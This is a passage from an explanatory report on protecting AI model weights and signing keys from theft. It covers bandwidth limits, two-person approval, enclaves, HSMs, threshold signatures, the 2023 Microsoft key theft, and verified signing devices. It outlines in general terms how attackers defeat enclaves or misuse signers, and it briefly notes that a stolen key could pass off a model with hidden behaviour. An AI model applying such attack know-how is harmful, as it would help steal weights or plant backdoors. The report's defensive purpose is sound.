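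A thief could also steal the know-how and train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and a person can pass some of it on in a short conversation. The thief would still have to pay for the training, which is a considerable obstacle for most attackers but perhaps not for a state.

### Limits on outgoing data

A bandwidth limit uses the size of the weights against the thief. For level 4, RAND suggests that all connections out of a protected site should together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, this allows

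0.05 × 10¹² bytes / 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes per second

At that rate, copying the whole model takes 20 years, even if nobody notices the theft. RAND wants the limit in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry more data, because an attacker who took over the site's computers could switch off a limit in software.

The real margin is smaller because, according to RAND, a copy with only 4 bits per weight still works fairly well, and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. If the compression Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model also worked on a large one, the theft would take about three years.

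The limit also restricts customers. At about four bytes of text per token, 1,600 bytes per second allows roughly 400 tokens per second for the whole site. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single GPU running a small model for eight users generated nearly 1,200 tokens per second. This may explain why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to it.

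Limits are more practical for a model that a company uses only for its own research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected network, or sending out only a plan for a weaker model to carry out. Full copies of the weights would travel between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

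The owner would also have to put the encrypted copies behind a similar limit. Otherwise a thief could download them from cloud storage at full speed and obtain the key later.

### Two-person approval and fewer copies

With two-person approval, a sensitive command takes effect only after two authorised people have agreed to it. Thiergart and colleagues recommend enforcing this through software or cryptography. One simple cryptographic method is to split a key K. The owner picks a random number K₁ of the same length and calculates

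K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

One person gets K₁ and the other gets K₂. Neither number alone reveals anything about K, but K₁ ⊕ K₂ = K.

For enclaves, the most important commands to cover are approving a new program and editing the key service's policy, since either can expose the weights. RAND also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve every new full copy of the weights. It warns that nobody should be able to bypass this approval, for example with an option to force a change through.

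The risk also grows with the number of people authorised to approve changes. If 50 people can approve changes and each has a 1 percent chance of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, and the chance that at least two do is about 9 percent. With ten people, these figures fall to about 10 percent and 0.4 percent. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is optimistic, because a spy agency that needs two people will try to recruit two. The second approver also has to understand the change well enough to notice that it is malicious.

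RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number is in the low tens, and others said reducing it that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's level 3 benchmark allows 20 people to make copies and 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives a thief fewer places to steal them from. From level 3 up, RAND allows only a few centrally managed copies. Researchers use these through software that lets them run or adjust the model but not read out its weights. This is inconvenient because many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access.

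### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published both an enclave design and an account of the protections it uses. The account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Its summary lists limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person authorisation, control over the software on staff computers, and a process for managing changes. It doesn't mention enclaves, although the list may not be complete.

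Anthropic aimed these measures at attackers who don't work for states, which makes them closer to RAND's level 3 than to level 4. Its policy at the time also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Some of the measures were unfinished. A passage from Anthropic's announcement, reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering, describes bandwidth limits that the company expected to reach in future.

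Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their enclave design a month later, in June 2025. It sets out principles and risks but doesn't state that Anthropic runs its models this way. OpenAI's chief information security officer and several Anthropic employees contributed to the draft level 5 standard, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Their participation doesn't commit either company to level 5.

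Academic teams have attacked enclave processors, Google has reviewed Intel's TDX module, and NCC Group has reviewed Amazon's claims about Nitro. These outside checks of components can't show whether a particular company keeps its best model's weights in a properly configured enclave, or how many other copies exist. Answering those questions would take an audit of the company itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks developing methods for such audits seventh in importance among the field's tasks, so there are probably no established methods yet.

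### Why Private Cloud Compute is a different case

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request so that only a server running approved software can read it, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. The system is meant to keep the request secret from everyone else, including Apple.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute provides little evidence about how well enclaves protect weights from theft, because Apple already has the weights. The servers could protect every request while an unencrypted copy of the model sat in a poorly guarded backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting weights as independent goals that need separate designs. A user wants to know whether the server stores or forwards a request. A model owner also needs to know who can get the decryption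 key and where the other copies of the weights are, which inspecting the server's software can't show.

Some of the engineering that protects users' data also helps protect weights. Locking administrators out of a server makes it harder to steal anything on it, including weights. Meta's Private Processing, which is designed to protect users' data, also makes weights harder to steal.

### Are enclaves worth it against states?

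The case for enclaves is that they remove many people and much software from the trusted computing base. RAND reports "overwhelming agreement" among its experts that enclaves were the next strategic step for protecting weights. Gekker and colleagues, who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, rank enclaves fourth in importance.

These are opinions, and the two studies are not fully independent because they share authors, including Nevo and a co-founder of Pattern Labs (now Irregular). The company discloses that it could profit from some of the second study's recommendations, though it mainly lists those on testing, auditing and standards.

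The published attacks are evidence that enclaves make theft harder, because a host's administrator needs a flaw such as Fabricked to read a protected virtual machine but can read an ordinary one without any flaw. Using an enclave reduces throughput by a few percent for well-tuned inference and adds the work of reviewing and approving the enclave's software.

Sceptics reply that states are the main threat to the most dangerous models and can reach the hardware. The parts for DDRop cost $159, but this price is a poor guide to a state's costs. RAND points out that a state agency already has tools and staff, so it spends little on one more operation. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers did not build current enclaves to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

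The physical attacks show what someone can do after reaching the server, but not how hard it is to get an interposer into a guarded data centre. A lack of reported thefts would not be reassuring, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

RAND's rule about independent layers helps settle part of the dispute. It requires four layers of defence at level 4 and eight at level 5, and each must hold even if all the others fail. A fully patched enclave can count as a layer against a network attacker. But today's enclaves depend on guards to stop attackers from opening the server, so the guards and the enclave count as one layer against physical attacks.

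An enclave's value therefore depends on who controls the building. A company that rents its servers gains the most, because the enclave shuts out the cloud provider's remote administrators, but the company has little control over who touches the machines. A company with its own guarded site can keep interposers out more easily and has fewer outsiders to exclude, so it would use an enclave mainly against hijacked accounts and its own staff. In both cases, the evidence supports using enclaves against criminals and remote attackers, but it does not support relying on current products to stop a state that can get to the hardware.

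Better hardware could narrow the disagreement. RAND recommends developing something like a hardware security module (HSM) for AI. An HSM is a dedicated device that keeps keys inside and performs operations with them on request. The AI version would let software run a model without reading its weights. Gekker and colleagues rank a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. Building one would be much harder than building an ordinary HSM, because it would have to protect a terabyte of data and several powerful GPUs instead of a few small keys.

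## Protecting signing keys

Companies have kept signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs) for decades, although nobody has built an HSM for a whole AI model. An HSM makes a key very hard to copy, but it does much less to stop an attacker from getting the HSM to sign false statements.

### Five kinds of key

| What the key signs | Who checks the signature | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
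| Firmware | The chip, at start-up | Run malicious software beneath the operating system |
| Enclave images | A key service, if its policy accepts anything from a trusted signer | Pass off a program that leaks the weights as an approved one |
| Model files | The server that loads the model | Swap the model for an altered copy, for example one with hidden behaviour |
| Access tokens | Every service that users log in to | Log in as anyone, including the administrator of the key service |
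| Attestation reports | Clients and key services | Describe an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave |

A thief with the key that signs enclave images, access tokens or attestation reports may also be able to obtain the weights, because each of these signatures can lead a key service to release the decryption key. A thief with the key that signs model files could pass off a tampered model to users as genuine, but the key doesn't reveal the weights.

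The keys also differ in how easily the owner can replace them. A login service can stop accepting a token key within hours. Chips often have the firmware key's public half, or a hash of it, burned into their fuses, so replacing that key may be impossible on machines already in use.

### How an HSM works

1. The HSM generates the key from its own source of random numbers and marks it as non-exportable.
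2. A server logs in to the HSM and sends the digest it wants signed, along with the name of the key.
3. The HSM checks that this server may use this key, calculates the signature and returns it.
4. For backup, the HSM encrypts the key so that only another approved HSM can decrypt it.

Many HSMs also have sensors that erase the keys if someone opens the case.

An enclave can do the same job as an HSM with an ordinary program, and is often chosen for its speed. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports that two small commercial HSMs make 12.5 and 13.7 ECDSA signatures per second. Large HSMs for data centres make thousands, but a single core of a server processor can typically make tens of thousands.

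| | HSM | Key in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | From about ten signatures per second to many thousands | Close to that of an ordinary server |
| Flexibility | Mostly a fixed list of commands | Any program |
| Physical resistance | Part of the design, but varies by model | Weak, since interposers have extracted signing keys |
| Certification | FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard with four levels, can cover the whole device | No equivalent in common use for a whole enclave |
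| Trusted code | The device's firmware, which is usually secret | The signing program, the processor's firmware and often a whole kernel |

An HSM is the better choice for a key that signs rarely and has to last for years, such as a firmware key. An enclave suits a login service that signs constantly and has to examine what it signs. Certification does not prove that an HSM is secure. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) cites past HSM flaws, including memory corruption, hardware bugs and timing leaks.

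### Getting a signature without the key

An attacker who takes over the server in step 2 can send the HSM a digest of anything. The HSM can't detect the fraud, because a digest of malicious firmware looks as random as a digest of genuine firmware. At 13.7 signatures per second, even a small device would produce nearly 1.2 million in a day.

Fabricked and Mior showed that an attacker can get AMD's secure processor to sign false reports without learning its attestation key.

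The damage depends on how long a signature stays valid. A forged token might expire after an hour, so the attacker has to keep forging new ones. An attacker may need only one signature on malicious firmware, and that signature remains valid after the owner has removed the attacker's access.

**Policy checks before signing.** If the server sends the whole message instead of a digest, the HSM or enclave can check it before signing. A token signer could reject any token that lasts longer than an hour or names an administrator. But it can't detect a token for a login that never happened unless it also checks the user's password or security key itself, which means moving more code into the HSM or enclave.

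A company that releases firmware once a month can limit its signing key to a few signatures a month. Rate limits do little for a login service, because it issues millions of tokens and a spy needs only a handful.

**Several approvers.** Some HSMs sign only after, say, three of five employees have inserted their smart cards. This works for firmware, enclave images and model files, but logins are too frequent to approve by hand. The approvers also need a way to confirm what the digest being signed represents, such as building the program independently and comparing its digest.

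### Threshold signatures

Requiring several approvers can protect an HSM, but the whole key is still inside it. A threshold signature scheme divides the key among several machines, which can sign without ever reassembling it. This is safer than splitting the key into two random-looking halves, because somebody has to recombine those before using the key.

Here is a toy version in which any two of three servers can sign. All arithmetic is modulo 11, and the private key is d = 5. The owner picks a random number, here 4, and gives server x the share

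5 + 4x (mod 11)

The three shares are points on a straight line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. Any two shares determine the line and so recover the key. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because a line through that point could have any value at x = 0.

To sign a message with the value 3, someone with the whole key would calculate 5 × 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Each server instead multiplies its own share by 3:

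| Server | Share | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

Anyone can now combine two of the partial signatures:

- Servers 1 and 2: 2 × 5 − 6 = 4
- Servers 2 and 3: 3 × 6 − 2 × 7 = 4
- Servers 1 and 3: 7 × 5 + 5 × 7 = 70, which is 4 modulo 11

Every pair of servers produces the right signature, and no server has seen the key. In the toy version, anyone could recover the key by dividing the signature by the message value, 3. BLS, a real scheme with the same structure, replaces the message value with a point on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do that division. ECDSA is harder to split among servers because its formula involves the inverse of a secret number, so the servers have to exchange extra messages.

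In this example the owner knew the whole key before dividing it. The servers can avoid this by generating their shares jointly.

An attacker now has to break into two machines, which adds real protection only if the machines don't share a weakness. Three SEV-SNP machines with the same firmware could all be compromised through the same flaw, so a mix of AMD and Intel machines and an HSM would be stronger. Each server also has to check requests for itself. If all three sign whatever the same front-end server sends them, an attacker who controls that server can get valid signatures as easily as before.

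### Public logs

A public log makes misuse of a signing key visible, though it doesn't prevent it. The signer adds every signed item to a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. Devices accept a signature only if it comes with proof that the item is on the list.

The proof is short because the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. A proof for a log with n entries contains about log₂ n hashes, so a million entries require about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. An attacker can still get malicious firmware signed, but has to publish its digest in the log before any device will run it. The owner then sees a log entry that matches no release.

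A public log only helps if somebody watches it and acts quickly. It suits firmware, enclave images and model files, which are few in number. A public list of logins would create a privacy problem, so a login service would keep a private record of the tokens it has issued.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), describes the group as affiliated with China. The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts.

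The attackers had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let them forge tokens for consumer email. A separate flaw let them into business and government email too. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one place, but had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Together, the key and the flaw gave the attackers access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

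Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it changed consumer keys by hand and stopped changing them altogether that year after the process caused a major outage. No system warned anyone that an old key was still active.

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft did not know how the attackers had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records the contents of memory when a program fails. It later found that it had no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure signing environment by mistake and the attackers had then reached it through an engineer's account they took over in 2021.

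Microsoft didn't detect the theft on its own. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail in a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. After Microsoft revoked the key, the investigation became easier because any use of the key had to be an attack.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It recommended several controls, and found that at least one major cloud company already used each of the first four:

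- **Isolated storage.** A non-exportable key in an HSM could not have ended up in a crash dump or a debugging system. The Board accepts that traditional HSMs may not be practical at every scale, but wants cloud companies to keep keys isolated and release them as little as possible.
- **Frequent automatic replacement.** With monthly replacement, a key from 2016 would have been useless in 2023, however the thieves had obtained it.
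- **Narrower keys.** A separate key for each customer would have limited the theft to that customer's accounts.
- **Stateful tokens.** The company records every token it issues and rejects any token that isn't in the record. This stops forgeries even when the signature is valid, but it doesn't work for outside companies that rely on the cloud provider's logins.
- **Complete logs.** Companies should log every access to a private key and keep the records for at least two years after the key expires.

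Stateful tokens may be the most useful of these against a copied key, because they don't depend on anyone knowing the key has leaked. They are weaker against an attacker who controls the signing service, since that service may also add the false tokens to the record.

### What Microsoft has changed

In November 2023, Microsoft announced a security programme that included plans to keep signing keys encrypted in storage, in transit and during computation, SecurityWeek reported. In September 2024, Microsoft announced that its consumer and business login systems now used its Managed HSM service to generate, store and automatically replace their token-signing keys.

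Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported in April that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines and that the service for Entra ID, the business login system, was still moving. By November, Microsoft reported that about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign for Entra ID had moved. It also said that one standard code library checked more than 94 percent of Entra ID tokens within the company, that it had divided up many types of key, and that stateful checks had high coverage for critical tokens.

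These are Microsoft's own figures. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, as saying that the changes address attack routes "that we suspect the actor used". He is right to be cautious, because a company can't be sure it has blocked the attacker's route if it doesn't know how it lost the key.

Microsoft says that the HSM service generates, stores and replaces the keys, but doesn't say whether it also makes each signature. The emphasis on confidential virtual machines suggests that these machines may hold the keys while they sign, probably for speed. If so, the keys depend on the same AMD and Intel protections that researchers keep breaking. This is less worrying for Microsoft than for a cloud customer, because Microsoft owns the servers and can guard them against physical attacks. If the HSM does make every signature, the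 confidential virtual machines are still useful because they make it harder to hijack the program that decides what to sign.

### Proving a device down to its circuit

Because an HSM does so little, researchers can prove much more about it than about a server. Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT built Knox, a framework for proving that a small HSM leaks nothing through its digital connections, including through timing. Their 2024 follow-up, Parfait, can handle public-key signatures.

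The noninterference theorem for seL4 can't be used here, because a signature depends on the secret key and anyone may see it. Knox instead uses a property called information-preserving refinement, which compares two arrangements:

device + driver ≈ emulator + specification

The specification is a short program that describes the commands and their answers. The driver is the software on an honest computer that turns a command into electrical signals and reads the reply. The emulator imitates the device's output wires at every clock tick, but it doesn't have the key. It can only send commands to the specification and receive the answers. The symbol ≈ means nobody can tell the two arrangements apart, whatever signals they send. If such an emulator exists, the wires can't reveal more than the answers do.

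If an HSM compares a PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit, its response time reveals how many leading digits were right. An emulator can't reproduce that timing because the specification outputs only whether the whole PIN was correct, so the proof fails and the developer finds the leak.

Athalye and colleagues found a subtler flaw in their own PIN device, which was supposed to allow only ten wrong guesses. The device took slightly longer to record a wrong guess than to reset the counter after a right one. Someone who cut the power at the right moment could keep guessing without limit. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because the program gave correct answers and recovered properly from power cuts.

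Parfait makes larger proofs possible by dividing them into steps between five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, C code, assembly code and the circuit. Parfait proves that if each level leaks nothing beyond the level above, the circuit leaks nothing beyond the specification.

The table gives lines of code, and the specifications leave out the definitions of standard cryptographic functions.

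| Device | Framework | Specification | Software | Circuit | Proof | Computer time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup | Knox | 32 | 190 | 2,670 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Password hasher | Knox | 5 | 240 | 3,020 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| Generator of one-time login codes | Knox | 10 | 360 | 2,950 | 830 | 52 minutes |
| ECDSA signer | Parfait | 40 | 2,300 | 13,500 or 3,000 | About 810 | 80 or 100 hours |
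| Password hasher | Parfait | 30 | 1,000 | 13,500 or 3,000 | About 510 | Under 10 minutes |

Each Parfait device has two figures for the circuit because the team verified it on two processors, Ibex and the smaller PicoRV32.

The signer has about one line of proof for every 20 lines of software and circuit, whereas seL4 had 24 lines of proof for every line of C. This comparison understates the proof work behind the signer, because Parfait reuses an existing library of verified cryptography and leaves much of the proving to an automatic solver. Athalye and colleagues don't report how much effort their first signer took, because they developed it together with the framework. Once the framework existed, adding the password hasher took two hours, and so did switching to the second processor.

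The verified signer makes only 1.1 signatures per second on Ibex, mainly because CompCert, the verified compiler, produces slower code than GCC. The same program compiled with GCC makes 8.1 signatures per second, not far below the commercial devices.

### What the device proofs assume

The proofs cover an attacker who has taken over the host computer and can set and read every digital wire. They exclude physical attacks, such as measuring power use or radio emissions. They also depend on the proof tools being correct, and a few of the connections between those tools are justified only by paper arguments that no computer has checked.

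The specification has to be right as well. Parfait's signer will sign any message it receives, so a hijacked host can misuse it as it could any other HSM. The specification also allows an honest operator to expose the private key by mistake. If ECDSA's secret number k is the same for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key. The signer derives k from a second key and a counter, which starts at zero whenever someone loads keys into the device. An operator who reloaded both keys from a backup would therefore make the signer repeat old values of k. The proof would still hold, because the specification describes this behaviour.

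The signer uses a counter because information-preserving refinement requires a deterministic specification, which rules out hardware random number generators. In an MIT thesis, Zhao (2024) proposes extending the definition to allow them.

### Why this doesn't work for a GPU server

A signing device runs one fixed program and handles one command at a time, so the researchers only had to prove that its processor runs that program correctly and without leaks, not that it runs every possible program correctly. A server's processor runs many programs that share its caches, so time protection for seL4 needs many more mechanisms.

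The time needed for checking also grows quickly. Parfait checked the Ibex signer at about 300 clock cycles per second. At that rate, checking one second of work by a 1.5-gigahertz core would take 57 days, even if the core were as simple as Ibex. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units. Athalye and colleagues write that checking even an Intel or AMD processor would require new techniques, because these processors reorder instructions as they run.

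Researchers also need the circuit's source code, which is public for Ibex but not for Nvidia's GPUs. It is also much easier to specify what a signer may reveal than what a language model may reveal. Forty lines can specify that a signer returns signatures and reveals nothing else about the key. A language model's answers all depend on its weights, so a specification that allows every correct answer could still allow an attacker to reconstruct the model.

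### Open roots of trust

A root of trust is the component that a machine relies on first. It checks the firmware's signature at start-up and often holds the key that identifies the device. Manufacturers have traditionally kept these designs secret, but two large projects publish theirs.

OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC manages, is a design for a complete security chip. Google announced in February 2025 that fabrication of production chips had begun. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a smaller block designed to be built into processors, GPUs and other chips, where it measures the firmware and signs attestation reports. Its second version adds hardware for signatures that should resist quantum computers.

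Ibex, the larger processor in the Parfait proofs, comes from OpenTitan, but Athalye and colleagues removed one kind of reset from it, replaced its multiplier, and surrounded it with about 500 lines of their own hardware code. Their proof therefore doesn't cover OpenTitan's start-up code, cryptographic accelerators or tamper sensors. They also mention that other researchers have used a tool called LeaVe to verify what information the timing of Ibex variants can reveal.

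Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra, as manufactured, appears to have a proof like Parfait's. Such a proof looks more achievable for Caliptra than for anything else inside a GPU, because the block is small, its source is public and its function is narrow. The proof would make the chip's attestation key harder to steal through a software flaw or a timing leak, but it would not protect the weights in the GPU's memory, which Caliptra doesn't control.
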